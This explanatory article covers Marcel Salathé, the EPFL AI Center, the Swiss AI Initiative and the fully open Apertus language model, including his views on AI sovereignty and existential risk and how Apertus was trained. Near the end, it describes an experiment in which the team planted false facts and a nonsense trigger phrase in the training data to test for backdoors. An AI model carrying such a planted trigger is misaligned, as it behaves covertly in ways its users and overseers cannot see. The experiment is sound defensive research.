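# Marcel Salathé, the EPFL AI Center and the Swiss AI Initiative's open models

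## Who is Marcel Salathé, and what do the EPFL AI Center and the Swiss AI Initiative do?

Marcel Salathé is a Swiss epidemiologist and a professor at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, where he co-founded the AI Center. EPFL and its sister university, ETH Zurich, run the Swiss AI Initiative, a publicly funded research programme whose best-known product is Apertus. Apertus is a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write, translate and answer questions. Its developers released it in September 2025, and version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026.

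Anyone can download Apertus, and its developers have also published the training code and the means to rebuild the training data. The EPFL AI Center's announcement of the newer version, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), gives the long-term goal as a "sovereign AI infrastructure". AI sovereignty means a country's ability to use, run and shape AI without depending on foreign companies or governments. Whether such a model gives a country of nine million people more of that ability is an open question. Salathé speaks about it in public, but he does not lead the model. Its leaders are Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut, both professors at EPFL, and Imanol Schlag, a research scientist at ETH Zurich.

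### From epidemics to AI

Salathé works in digital epidemiology, the study of disease through very large data sets, often with machine learning. According to RegHorizon's short biography, *Marcel Salathé*, he earned a doctorate at ETH Zurich, did two years of postdoctoral research at Stanford and joined the Penn State University faculty in 2010, in a centre for infectious disease dynamics. He moved to EPFL in the summer of 2015 and heads the Digital Epidemiology Lab there. His posts still span the life sciences and computer science.

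The pandemic made him widely known in Switzerland. He led the digital epidemiology group of the national Covid-19 science taskforce and belonged to the team that developed DP-3T (Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing), a method for warning people who had been near someone infected. Phones with a DP-3T app exchange random codes over Bluetooth. When a user tests positive and agrees to share the result, the app releases that user's codes, and every other phone checks whether it has stored any of them. No central server stores a record of who met whom. Apple and Google built their exposure notification system on this work, and contact-tracing apps in many countries, including Switzerland's SwissCovid, used that system.

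Accounts differ on how large a part Salathé had in SwissCovid. In *Schweizer KI-Professor zerpflückt die Weltuntergangs-Panik*, an article in the newspaper Blick, Bolzern (2026) credits him with leading the app's development, while RegHorizon lists him only as a member of the DP-3T group. The case also has some bearing on sovereignty, because academics drew up the protocol but it reached the public through operating systems that two American companies control.

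In 2016, well before the AI Center existed, Salathé founded the EPFL Extension School, which offers online courses in digital technology to people outside the field. He was its academic director for five years. He also started the Applied Machine Learning Days, now one of Europe's larger conferences on the practical uses of machine learning. His book *Kompass Künstliche Intelligenz*, an introduction for lay readers, came out in 2025.

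### The EPFL AI Center

EPFL launched the Center at the end of 2023. GGBA, the region's investment promotion agency, covered it in a notice dated 5 December, *EPFL’s new AI Center to pioneer AI research and collaboration in Switzerland* (2023). EPFL named Salathé co-director alongside Pascal Frossard, a professor of electrical engineering who works on interpretable machine learning and image analysis.

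Salathé still had the title of co-director in mid-September 2026, when Bolzern quoted him. *Switzerland and AI*, an EPFL magazine article of March 2025, calls his position "academic co-director". The executive director has a separate post, which Scarlet Schwiderski-Grosche held alongside the two professors. The EPFL AI Center appointed Amina Chebira to that post from 1 October 2026, which did not in itself change Salathé's position.

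The Center mostly coordinates work that happens elsewhere in the university. Its members include over 110 professors, who do much of the research in their own laboratories and with their own grants. For example, the European Research Council will fund a project on why different neural networks come to represent the same meaning in similar ways, with €4 million going to EPFL physicist Matthieu Wyart's team over six years (Machado, 2026, *Matthieu Wyart awarded ERC Synergy Grant*). The Center's own programmes include fellowships for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, partnerships with companies, support for AI start-ups and an initiative in Geneva for humanitarian organisations. It also coordinates AI teaching across EPFL and runs the Applied Machine Learning Days.

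In November 2025 the EPFL AI Center held a citizens' assembly on AI with the University of Geneva and Demoscan, an association that works on citizen deliberation. Salathé had explained the purpose in EPFL's magazine that March: "we want to understand what the public thinks about AI". The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) combines a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland with 20 proposals from the 40 citizens who took part. Organisers had picked those 40 at random to reflect the region's diversity. The proposals centre on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. They are non-binding advice to policymakers. People used AI heavily but worried about cyberattacks, deepfakes and their privacy, which the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* calls a paradox. Salathé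 said before the event that he wanted to hold an assembly every year.

### The Swiss AI Initiative and its supercomputer

The Swiss AI Initiative has a narrower purpose and a wider membership than the Center. It aims to openly develop foundation models, general models that others adapt to particular uses. EPFL and ETH Zurich launched it in December 2023, just as EPFL was opening its AI Center, so the two are easy to confuse.

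Independence from large technology companies was part of the case for the Swiss AI Initiative from the start. In the EPFL AI Center's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI* (2024), Christian Wolfrum, ETH Zurich's vice president for research, argued that scientists should take the lead in AI and not leave the field to a few multinationals. He saw this as the only way Switzerland could guarantee independent research and its digital sovereignty. The plans included models for robotics, medicine and climate science.

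The two universities later set up the Swiss National AI Institute to operate the Initiative, and they share leadership equally. A steering committee sets the direction and decides who gets resources. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Organization* lists six voting members. Ana Klimovic, Andreas Krause and Siddhartha Mishra represent ETH Zurich's AI centre, and Jaggi, Bosselut and Frossard represent EPFL's. Joost VandeVondele of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) attends as an observer. Salathé, who founded the EPFL AI Center with Frossard, does not have a vote. The Center and the Initiative share some programmes, including a postdoctoral fellowship whose third call for applications closed on 9 November 2026, according to EPFL.

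The Swiss AI Initiative says it draws on more than 800 researchers from over ten Swiss academic institutions, including 70 professors who specialise in AI. Its strategic partner is Swisscom, a telecommunications company majority-owned by the Swiss state. The initiative's cash budget is modest. The ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland* puts the board's grant at 20 million Swiss francs for 2025 to 2028, an average of five million a year. The universities and outside funders also contribute.

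Computing time is worth much more. The Initiative uses Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano operated by CSCS, a unit of ETH Zurich. Alps has more than 10,000 Grace Hopper chips from the American company Nvidia, and in March 2025 it ranked seventh in the world and second in Europe. Researchers measure their use of it in GPU hours. A GPU hour is one hour of work by one AI chip.

Published figures for the Initiative's allotment vary between 10 and 20 million GPU hours because they count different things:

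- **10 million** is the starting endowment. The EPFL AI Center promised ten million hours over the twelve months after the March 2024 announcement, as much as one chip could do in over 1,100 years. The Swiss AI Initiative attached the same sum to a first phase that ran until September 2024.
- **10 to 20 million** is the amount the Initiative planned to hand out to research projects in a year. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Call for Large Grants* gives this range for 2025, and the EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative* repeats it for 2026.
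- **Over 20 million** is the yearly total to which the Initiative has access, according to the EPFL AI Center's *A language model built for the public good*, an announcement of July 2025. The project grants presumably come out of this total.

All of these are commitments or plans, not records of hours used. Running 10,000 chips without a break for a year would deliver about 88 million GPU hours, so 20 million is a little under a quarter of the machine's yearly capacity. Even at one franc an hour, those 20 million hours would be worth four times the ETH Board's average yearly grant.

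Researchers apply for this time in open calls. A large grant lasts a year and typically covers more than 500,000 GPU hours; small grants last six months. Under the 2025 rules for large grants, at least one scientific lead had to hold a permanent or tenure-track post in the ETH Domain (two universities and four federal research institutes). Companies, other universities and foreign partners could join. The Initiative set aside about two million francs that year for project staff, provided applicants found 50 per cent matching funds, and offered help from its engineers. International experts reviewed the proposals and judged, among other things, the expected value of the models, data or tools each project would release.

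### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A finished language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. A model learns its parameters in two stages. In pretraining, the longer stage, it learns from raw text. The first version of Apertus learned from 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and behave as its developers intend.

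Developers differ in how much of this they publish. People can use a closed model only through its owner's service, as with Claude, from the American company Anthropic. The owner can change the model, raise the price or cut off access. With an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights and run the model independently, but the training data and full training code may stay secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases models of this kind, which people often loosely call open source. A fully open model, such as Apertus 1.5, comes with its weights, training code and training data, or the means to rebuild that data.

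The weights are enough to run a model without a foreign supplier. The data matters to anyone who wants to know what went into the model or to rebuild it differently. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) complain in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, the technical report on Apertus, that developers of open-weight models often reveal little about their data beyond the number of tokens. Outsiders then have no good way to check whether a developer respected opt-outs, which are machine-readable requests from websites asking AI companies not to collect their pages for training. Swisscom (2025) said at the first release of Apertus that users can inspect any part of its training process. Apertus was not the first model of this type, and the technical report credits earlier work by EleutherAI, the Allen Institute for AI, LLM360 and BigScience.

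The same report largely clarifies Salathé's role in the model. Its front page lists about a hundred people: a core team of 17, some 70 contributors, 12 advisors, and Bosselut, Jaggi and Schlag as leads. Neither Salathé nor Frossard is among them. Salathé is connected to Apertus through the Center he co-directs, which leads the Initiative jointly with its counterpart in Zurich. His remarks about the model are informed commentary from someone close to the project, but establishing what the developers intended requires their own statements.

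### The meetings of open-model builders

The Initiative has also tried to bring together groups that build open models elsewhere. In July 2025 the two AI centres hosted the first International Open-Source LLM (large language model) Builders Summit in Geneva. Anchisi and Meyer (2025) report in *Open-source Swiss language model to be released this summer* that about 50 organisations and projects took part. Participants saw a preview of the model that became Apertus.

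A second meeting followed at EPFL on 9 February 2026, the day before the Applied Machine Learning Days. The EPFL AI Center's *Open-Source LLM Builders Summit* (2026) reports that participants said the most important know-how, such as data mixtures and failed experiments, is often shared privately and never published. It adds that university careers reward papers but do little for the engineers who keep large training runs going. Several participants questioned whether sovereign AI has to mean one model per country and suggested a coalition to pool computing power and agree on technical standards, which one person called a "NATO of AI".

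The organisers decided to aim for two summits a year. They wanted the next one to produce firmer recommendations for governments and funders, and regular channels for the main model builders to exchange technical knowledge. It took place on 30 September 2026, and the Swiss AI Initiative titled it "Blueprints for Global Collaboration".

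## What does Salathé argue about open models and Swiss independence in AI?

Salathé supports Apertus, but he does not expect it to make Switzerland independent in AI. He thinks almost no country can achieve full independence. He advises investing in people who can make good use of AI wherever it comes from, and he sees Apertus mainly as a research tool.

He has argued this in talks, press interviews and a newsletter, *Engineering Prompts*. The EPFL AI Center also produces a podcast, *Inside AI*, but it is not a known source for his views on the subject.

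### The book

The publisher presents *Kompass Künstliche Intelligenz* as a guide to the greatest technological revolution of all time and to how people can stay in control of it. A French edition followed in October 2025, and Salathé discussed it in an interview with the French-language Swiss newspaper Le Temps. According to the summary in Ground News' *with Ia, We Are Living the Greatest Technological Revolution in Our Lives* (2025), he was optimistic and suggested ways to move towards "a certain form of digital sovereignty".

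In the book he goes further and writes that it is no exaggeration to call AI "the most important invention in the history of mankind". In *How do you keep up with AI?* (2026), Pascal Couchepin, a former member of the Swiss federal government, recommended the book to readers of his column but thought this line perhaps a little rash. But if Salathé is even roughly right, a country that depends on foreign AI would lose a great deal if its suppliers cut it off.

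### Sovereignty as a "pipe dream"

Salathé had been much blunter a few months before the Le Temps interview, in *AI Sovereignty* (2025), a newsletter essay from about July of that year. He called AI sovereignty "a pipe dream, an illusion" for virtually every country except the United States and possibly China. He defined a sovereign nation as one that can decide how to develop and deploy AI without any external constraint. Such a nation would need substantial computing power under its direct control, infrastructure that other nations cannot restrict, extensive data, a deep pool of engineers and researchers, regulation free from outside pressure, and energy independence.

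By Salathé's count, Switzerland has one of the six, talent. It makes no chips, depends on others for energy, and has limited data because it is small and careful about privacy. It can write its own rules, but EU law heavily influences them, and Switzerland has no say in that law. Salathé does not think money or political will can fix this. Making advanced chips takes decades of accumulated expertise, and the shortage of data reflects deep-rooted attitudes to privacy as well as the law.

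He also doubts that most countries should want this kind of independence, because they are too small for it. The EU, with 450 million people, could in theory reach the necessary scale, and he called its lack of decisive action "incredibly disappointing".

Much of this argument depends on how strictly Salathé defines sovereignty. Few countries could meet all six conditions at once, and Chatham House, the London policy institute, goes further, concluding that even the United States and China cannot be fully self-sufficient in AI. But a country that fails the test may still have some control, and more control may be worth paying for. Salathé soon took up this point himself. Reletter's listing of his newsletter, *Engineering Prompts*, includes an issue from around September 2025 titled "AI Sovereignty Is a Spectrum, Not a Switch". He opened it by saying that readers could easily misinterpret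 the first essay, for example as advice against investing in chips. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a Brookings Institution report by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), likewise treats the problem as one of balancing autonomy and interdependence. Salathé's remark to Le Temps about "a certain form" of sovereignty fits his later view of sovereignty as a matter of degree.

### Talent instead of self-sufficiency

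Salathé recommends that small and mid-sized countries aim for "talent sovereignty", a strong supply of people who can build on AI in their own fields. They can quickly turn the leading AI systems into products and services. He expects most of the wealth from AI to come from applications in the long run, though he grants that selling AI chips is good business. Strong talent also attracts foreign partners and investment.

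In *AI Sovereignty*, Salathé also argues that skilled people can adapt foreign AI to local values and laws. He gives the Swiss language-model project as an example and praises it as the kind of targeted initiative that makes sense. The example is imperfect because the Apertus team trained its own model instead of adapting a foreign one, but it shows that he saw no conflict between dismissing full sovereignty and supporting a national model.

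Salathé was surprised by how little attention governments pay to talent. He called the discussion of cuts to Swiss education and research budgets "deeply concerning". He also cited CSRankings, which ranks computer science departments by their publications and had no EU university in its top 20 for 2015 to 2025. He acknowledged that talent means more than conference papers. He attributed the American lead largely to early government investment, which private investment tends to follow.

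### What he told Swico about Apertus

On 21 May 2026 Salathé spoke to Swico, the trade association of the Swiss digital industry. His slides, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), cover Apertus's role in AI sovereignty, the rise of AI agents and Switzerland's position in AI.

Salathé called Apertus the best fully open academic model in the world, but said it does not compare with commercial models, for legal and resource reasons. "Fully open" excludes open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, and "academic" excludes models from companies, so a model could lead this group and still be far behind the systems most people use.

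He said the benefit of Apertus is that it makes research on AI possible. He stressed that the developers are transparent about the whole process, not only the parameters. Researchers who have only a model's weights can test how it behaves, but they cannot easily trace that behaviour to the training data. This case for a public model is narrower than the claim that it could replace foreign ones, and it is easier to defend because a model does not have to be the best in the world to be useful for research.

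The slides gave June 2026 for version 1.5, which came out on 24 July, and the winter of 2026–27 for version 2.

Salathé's remarks on openness are about Apertus. He is not known to have said whether developers should publish the weights of the most capable models, or to have taken a general position on open science.

### The age of agents

Salathé also told Swico that AI had moved from the era of chatbots, which he dated from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, to the age of agents, which he dated from December 2025. A chatbot answers a prompt, while an agent repeatedly reasons about a task, takes an action and uses the result to decide on the next step. He said chatbots were brilliant with language but limited in carrying things out, whereas agents are highly competent at both.

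He gave two causes: the models had become more intelligent, and the tools around them had gained more abilities, better memory and access to the user's data. The second affects sovereignty because a company may go beyond sending questions to a foreign chatbot and give a foreign agent access to files and let it act on them. This makes switching or losing a supplier more disruptive.

### The score table

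Near the end of the talk, Salathé scored four economies on five dimensions, with 100 as the highest score, for today and for "tomorrow", which he did not date. Each cell below gives today's score followed by his forecast.

| | USA | China | EU and UK | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 100 → 100 | 75 → 70 | 45 → 55 | 50 → 50 |
| Energy | 100 → 100 | 85 → 90 | 45 → 50 | 55 → 55 |
| Data | 100 → 100 | 85 → 85 | 60 → 65 | 50 → 55 |
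| Talent | 90 → 85 | 70 → 75 | 80 → 80 | 100 → 95 |
| Putting AI to use | 100 → 100 | 35 → 40 | 55 → 60 | 70 → 75 |
| Sum | 490 → 485 | 350 → 360 | 285 → 310 | 325 → 330 |

The sums are unweighted, so a point for energy counts as much as a point for computing. The slides give no method for any of the scores, so the numbers are best read as an expert's impressions. On these figures, Switzerland is close behind China and ahead of the EU and UK. Its lead over the EU and UK shrinks from 40 points to 20 in the forecast. Ten points of that loss come from computing, where Salathé expects the EU and UK to gain ten points and Switzerland none. Energy and talent account for five points each.

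Salathé's definition of talent favours a small country because he scored the density of AI researchers and engineers, not their number. Switzerland can have the highest density in the world and still have far fewer specialists than the United States, and building a leading model takes a certain number of people whatever the size of the country. But Switzerland would be ahead of the EU and UK even without the talent row, by 225 to 205, because Salathé also rates it higher on computing, energy and putting AI to use.

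The scores are also closer to a measure of competitiveness than of the sovereignty Salathé described in his 2025 essay. In the essay, he asked whether a country controls its computing power and whether others can restrict it. At Swico, he defined computing as access to leading hardware, which a country can have without controlling it. The Alps supercomputer, for instance, runs on American chips. The table omits regulatory autonomy, one of the essay's six conditions, and adds the ability to bring AI into products and companies, where he rates Switzerland second only to the United States.

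Switzerland scores 155 out of 300 on the material inputs to AI, which are computing, energy and data. The EU and UK score 150, China 245 and the United States 300. If Salathé is right, Switzerland should be good at applying and adapting AI, and at judging which systems to trust. Its engineers could also move a company from one supplier to another, but if all the leading suppliers were lost at once, they would lack the computing power and data to build an equivalent. Talent can also leave the country, and it is the only Swiss score that Salathé expects to fall.

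### A test of the strategy

This weakness became a practical concern on 12 June 2026, three weeks after the Swico talk, when the US government suddenly restricted foreign access to some of Anthropic's most advanced models. According to The Korea Times' *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership*, countries had until then largely taken such access for granted and expected to compete in the services built on top. Salathé's advice in 2025 had rested on much the same expectation. One reader who agreed with his essay had complained that hypothetical questions such as "what if the US pulls the plug tomorrow" had used up an hour with a customer.

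Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the main international reaction as alarm that Washington held a "kill switch", which strengthened the case for AI sovereignty. The episode supports Salathé's earlier point that countries such as Switzerland depend on others, but it is harder to reconcile with his reassurance that such interdependence has, by and large, made the world more stable and prosperous. Talent would still be useful after a cut-off, but more useful with a domestic model to work with. Apertus could therefore also serve as a fallback, a benefit Salathé did not list at Swico.

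### Jobs

In World Radio Switzerland's *Prof. Marcel Salathé* (2025), an interview broadcast that June, Salathé discussed whether AI will take people's jobs. Around September, he wrote about a Stanford paper that seemed to show AI destroying jobs for young people. He mocked headlines about an "entry-level apocalypse" and said in his title that the paper was "Not What You Think". He is not known to have forecast how many jobs AI will create or destroy in Switzerland. By May 2026, he was describing agents as highly competent at carrying out tasks, so his doubts about a paper from the chatbot era may not reflect what he expects now.

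### Severe risk and regulation

Salathé has consistently dismissed the danger that AI could escape human control. Avis d'experts, a Swiss website that collects academics' media appearances, lists an interview of 17 October 2025 under his words "We've never lost control, and I don't see why we should today".

He returned to the subject in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and wrote that people building AI believed it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at the company, then put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Salathé told Bolzern that we will all die one day, "but not because of AI", and that AI in health care will help us live longer.

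Salathé gave his reasons in an interview with the Zurich newspaper Tages-Anzeiger, reported in Corriere del Ticino's *«Moriremo tutti, ma non a causa dell'IA»* (2026). He expects AI to help produce antiviral drugs and new antibiotics. He called Hubinger's figure extremely irresponsible and said it was plucked from the air, with no evidence behind it. Asked whether the existential risk was zero, he said it basically was, though as a scientist he should never say 0 per cent.

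Salathé also attacked the motives of Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who had called for slower development and new rules. He asked people to imagine the head of Roche, the Swiss drug company, demanding that the industry slow down while Roche kept making new medicines. He argued that the AI executives want to protect their enormous investments and that regulation would help them by hindering new competitors.

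The suspicion about motives is reasonable, but it does not settle how large the risk is, because a company can profit from a warning that is also true. As Bolzern points out, Hubinger has been giving nearly the same warning since 2022, when Anthropic was still a start-up and had far less to protect. Salathé's complaint about missing evidence also applies to his own estimate of practically zero, since the reported interview gives no calculation for it. The Roche comparison partly works against him, because drug companies already need a regulator's approval before selling a new medicine.

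In 2026 Salathé objected to rules that large companies want for their own benefit, but he has not made a general case against regulation. In EPFL's magazine in March 2025, he said he wanted policymakers to take account of citizens' voices, and the citizens' assembly's proposals include regulation.

In November 2026 he applied the argument to Europe. Atlantico's *L’IA va-t-elle nous tuer… ou juste laisser l’Europe sur le bas-côté ?* (2026) presents his view that talk of catastrophe mainly serves to lock up the market. He thinks the real danger is that fear will paralyse Europe and make it miss the industrial revolution of its generation.

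## How was Apertus built, and what does "fully open" mean in practice?

The Apertus team trained its small model (8 billion parameters) and its large one (70 billion) in nearly the same way. It trained each on 15 trillion tokens of data, about 40 per cent of which was not in English. Training the large model used up to 4,096 of the Alps supercomputer's chips at once. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe the process, including some things that failed, in a technical report of more than a hundred pages.

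By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. For the large model that gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The team's more detailed count is 6.74 × 10²⁴, 7 per cent higher. The rule of thumb leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it, and this accounts for nearly all of the difference.

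The main training run took around 6 million GPU hours, not counting time lost to failures and slow early running. The team thinks it could now train the same model in about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, including overheads. That would take nearly 9 million GPU hours and about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Two such runs would use most of the Swiss AI Initiative's yearly allotment of over 20 million GPU hours.

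Changes to the standard design saved some of this work. In a trial with a 3-billion-parameter model, the new design matched a conventional one after 30 to 40 per cent fewer tokens. Midway through training the small model, the team also tried less precise arithmetic, which was 26 per cent faster. After another 300 billion tokens, the model's predictions got markedly worse, so the team switched back.

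### Choosing and filtering the data

Most of the text comes from public collections of web pages, supplemented by computer code, mathematics, Wikipedia and translated documents. Training began with broad web text and moved towards higher-quality pages, with more mathematics and code. The team also collected about 6.8 billion tokens of Swiss material, such as court decisions and parliamentary debates, but left it out to keep pretraining as neutral as possible.

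Before training, the team filtered the text in several steps:

- **Opt-outs.** A website can list the crawlers it does not want in a file called robots.txt. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they collect a page. The Apertus team took the files as they stood in January 2025 and applied them to web crawls going back to 2013. If a site blocked even one of a list of AI crawlers, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, all its pages came out. This removed about 8 per cent of the English data and 4 per cent of the rest.
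- **Personal data.** Software replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers. It skipped code and mathematics, where it raised too many false alarms.
- **Toxic text.** Classifiers scored web pages in nine languages, and the team removed the worst 5 per cent in each.

Each filter has gaps. The team checked robots.txt only for the million largest English and million largest non-English sites in its data, and it treated a missing file as consent. Because the file applies only to its own site, it does not protect copies of an article elsewhere. The personal-data filter looks for fixed patterns, so names and home addresses get through. The team did not filter for toxicity outside the 20 best-represented languages.

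Obeying opt-outs might make a model worse, since publishers with good material have the most reason to block crawlers. Dongyang Fan and other members of the team examined this "data compliance gap" in a separate paper. For the technical report, the team tested a related restriction, using only permissively licensed examples in post-training. They trained the small model with and without this restriction and compared the two versions on 13 benchmark scores. The report gives an average loss of 5.8 per cent, though the 13 scores in its table work out at nearly 7 per cent. The whole net loss comes from two ways of scoring one general-knowledge test, MMLU, while gains and losses on the other eleven measures cancel out. This experiment cannot show how the missing 8 per cent of English web text affected the model.

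### The Goldfish objective

Language models can memorise passages and recite them, which creates copyright and privacy problems. The team tried to prevent this during pretraining with a method called the Goldfish objective. Normally a model predicts every token in a text and learns from each error. Under the Goldfish objective, it gets no correction for a small share of tokens:

L = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

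L is the error that training is meant to reduce, and P is the probability the model gave to the correct token, xᵢ. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts toward the error and 0 if it is left out, and |G| is the number of tokens that count.

Suppose the training text contains "The fox ran across the frozen lake", but training doesn't correct the model's guess at "frozen". The model still uses "frozen" as context when it predicts "lake". If someone later asks it to continue "The fox ran across the", it has to choose a word that is likely in general, perhaps "road", and it stops reproducing the original sentence.

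Apertus leaves out 2 per cent of tokens, or about ten in a 500-token passage. It chooses them using a calculation over a 50-token window of text, so an exact copy of a passage has gaps in the same places, and the model cannot fill them in by seeing the passage again.

To test this, the team planted extracts from out-of-copyright books in the training data, repeating some up to 128 times. It then gave the finished models the start of each extract and measured how much their continuations overlapped with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. Repetition made almost no difference to the large model, which scored 0.188 on extracts it had seen 128 times and 0.178 on extracts the team had not planted.

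However, 22 of the 10,672 planted extracts scored 0.7 or more, all from much-copied works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. The web holds many versions of these works with slightly different line breaks or spacing. A difference of one token moves the gaps, so the model can learn from one copy what was hidden in another. The method is therefore weakest for texts that many sites reproduce, which could include popular song lyrics.

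Nobody has trained a 70-billion-parameter Apertus without the Goldfish objective, so the large model has no exact control. The team made that comparison with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, trained on a much smaller set of text. In those smaller models, the objective sharply reduced recitation, and scores on other tasks held up.

### Post-training and the Swiss AI Charter

Post-training began with about four million example prompts and answers in 149 languages. About 46,000 of them taught the model Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, in its six written varieties. The team then refined the model's behaviour by having other AI systems grade possible answers.

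For each prompt, the model wrote ten answers, which the grader scored. Further answers came from open-weight models made by Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba. An answer's reward was the share of the model's own ten answers that it matched or outscored. Training made high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely.

On technical and factual questions, the grader was an existing model trained on preferences that people and AI had curated together. About 73,000 prompts concerned moral, political or cultural controversies. The team wanted a standard suited to Switzerland for these, so it wrote the Swiss AI Charter, dated August 2025. Its 11 articles cover topics such as preventing harm, respecting autonomy and building consensus. Article 10 requires that "ultimate control and decision-making authority always remain with humans".

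Alibaba's Qwen3-32B rated each answer against the Charter on a scale from 1 to 9. In *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, a slide presentation from before the release of version 1.5, Schlag writes that "a diversity" of open-weight models judged answers by the Charter, but the technical report names only Qwen3-32B in that role. The same model classified which prompts were controversial, so a Chinese model had a large part in determining where Swiss values applied and what they required. Its classifications agreed with those of human volunteers 73 per cent of the time, and the volunteers themselves were unanimous on only about half the prompts.

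The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the Charter, of whom about 88 per cent passed an attention check. On average, 97.3 per cent of those with an opinion agreed that chatbots should follow a given article, or about 91 per cent when neutral answers are included in the total. The team concluded that the Charter captures shared Swiss values. That is a strong conclusion for a small sample recruited through an online panel and a university laboratory, and few people anywhere would object to accurate answers or the prevention of harm. The survey also did not test whether Apertus follows the Charter. The Swiss AI Initiative plans to open the Charter to wider public participation.

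### What the team publishes

The team releases the weights, before and after post-training, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Besides the training code and the scripts for rebuilding the pretraining data, it publishes:

- saved copies of the models from different points in training
- the training logs
- the post-training data and the tests
- the Charter and a recommended set of standing instructions for chatbots

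Schlag, himself a project leader, compares this with what other developers share. The last column of his comparison covers OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 series.

| | Apertus | Qwen, DeepSeek | Mistral | Llama | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Code to run the model | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Training code | yes | partly | partly | partly | no |
| Training data | yes | no | no | no | no |
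| Open licence | yes | yes | yes | partly | no |

In the table, only the training data row separates Apertus from all the other models. A publisher can use the scripts to check whether its pages went into Apertus. With an open-weight model, the publisher can only try to prompt the model to recite those pages, and if it doesn't, that is little evidence that they weren't used.

Openness also lets outsiders look for deliberate tampering. As an experiment, the Apertus team planted false facts about Pokémon in the training data, along with a trigger, a nonsense phrase meant to make the model reply in German. The team published all these documents, so other researchers can test whether the false facts and the trigger survived post-training. Users of an open-weight model have no comparable way to check for planted triggers.

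Few outsiders could repeat the whole process, because that would take millions of GPU hours. Most can only inspect the data, rerun the tests or reproduce parts of the training on a smaller scale. Post-training is also only partly open. Anyone can read the answers that Qwen and Llama models contributed, but those models' training data is secret, so outsiders can't trace why Qwen3-32B preferred one answer to another.

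### How many languages?

Descriptions of Apertus give very different numbers of languages. The Swiss AI Initiative's home page for the project, *Apertus*, lists "1000+", while Hack Apertus, a series of hackathons built around the model, lists "1,800+". The standing instructions in LM Studio's *Apertus v1.5*, a page for people who run models on their own computers, refer to "hundreds".

Apertus's pretraining data includes 1,811 languages, but many of them appear very little. In the web collection that supplied most of the non-English text, the 40 largest languages account for nearly 98 per cent of documents, and the other 1,770 or so share the remaining 2.4 per cent. Since non-English text made up about 40 per cent of the pretraining data, those smaller languages together contributed roughly 1 per cent of the total.

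Apertus was trained on over 1,800 languages, but that doesn't mean people can use it in all of them. Post-training covered 149 languages, and the team's tests covered 94. Schlag claims only that the model can hold a conversation in "dozens".

### Does Apertus comply with the EU AI Act?

Claims about Apertus's compliance with the EU AI Act have grown stronger over time. At the first release, Swisscom said that the developers had given "due consideration" to the Act's transparency obligations. The technical report describes the models as designed to comply with the Act's data provisions. Schlag states in his slides that Apertus satisfies the Act's rules for base models and that, of the model families he compares, only Apertus complies with Article 53. That article requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, respect copyright opt-outs and publish a summary of their training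 data.

Apertus has a good case on all three counts, since its developers publish far more than a summary. But this is the developers' own assessment, and no regulator or independent auditor is known to have confirmed it. The technical report refers readers to an analysis of Swiss law by David Rosenthal and Livio Veraldi, who were both advisers to the project.

Schlag also promises "no illegal data" and "no memorisation" in his slides. The 22 recited extracts contradict the promise of no memorisation, though they came from texts that anyone may copy. Automatic filters cannot guarantee that trillions of tokens contain no illegal data.

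### Apertus 1.5 and Apertus Mini

For version 1.5, the team continued training the existing models instead of starting again. Swiss AI's model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, lists another 4 trillion tokens for the small model and another 2 trillion for the large one, for totals of 19 and 17 trillion. By the same rule of thumb as before, the large model's extra training took about 13 per cent as much computation as its original run.

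The new tokens included images and audio, and the models now accept both, though they still reply only in text. They can take in 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before. Developers can switch on a thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it answers. The team also improved the models' use of outside tools such as search, but the models cannot yet call tools in thinking mode. This makes it harder to build agents with them, because agents have to alternate between reasoning and acting.

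Version 1.5 was less open at release than its predecessor. Swiss AI promised to publish the technical report, benchmark results and intermediate copies of the models in the following weeks. Users must now share an email address and accept a usage policy to download the weights.

The model card also advises users to download new weights every six months. If someone asks the team to delete personal data, the team can change its filters and release an updated model, but it cannot alter copies that people have already downloaded.

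The team had also recently introduced Apertus Mini, a set of 16 compact models for less powerful hardware. According to CSCS (2026), these models rely on distillation and quantisation. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one's predictions, which Schlag expects to make training small models about ten times more efficient. Quantisation stores each parameter less precisely to save space. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but only about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

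## Does a publicly built model make Switzerland less dependent on foreign AI?

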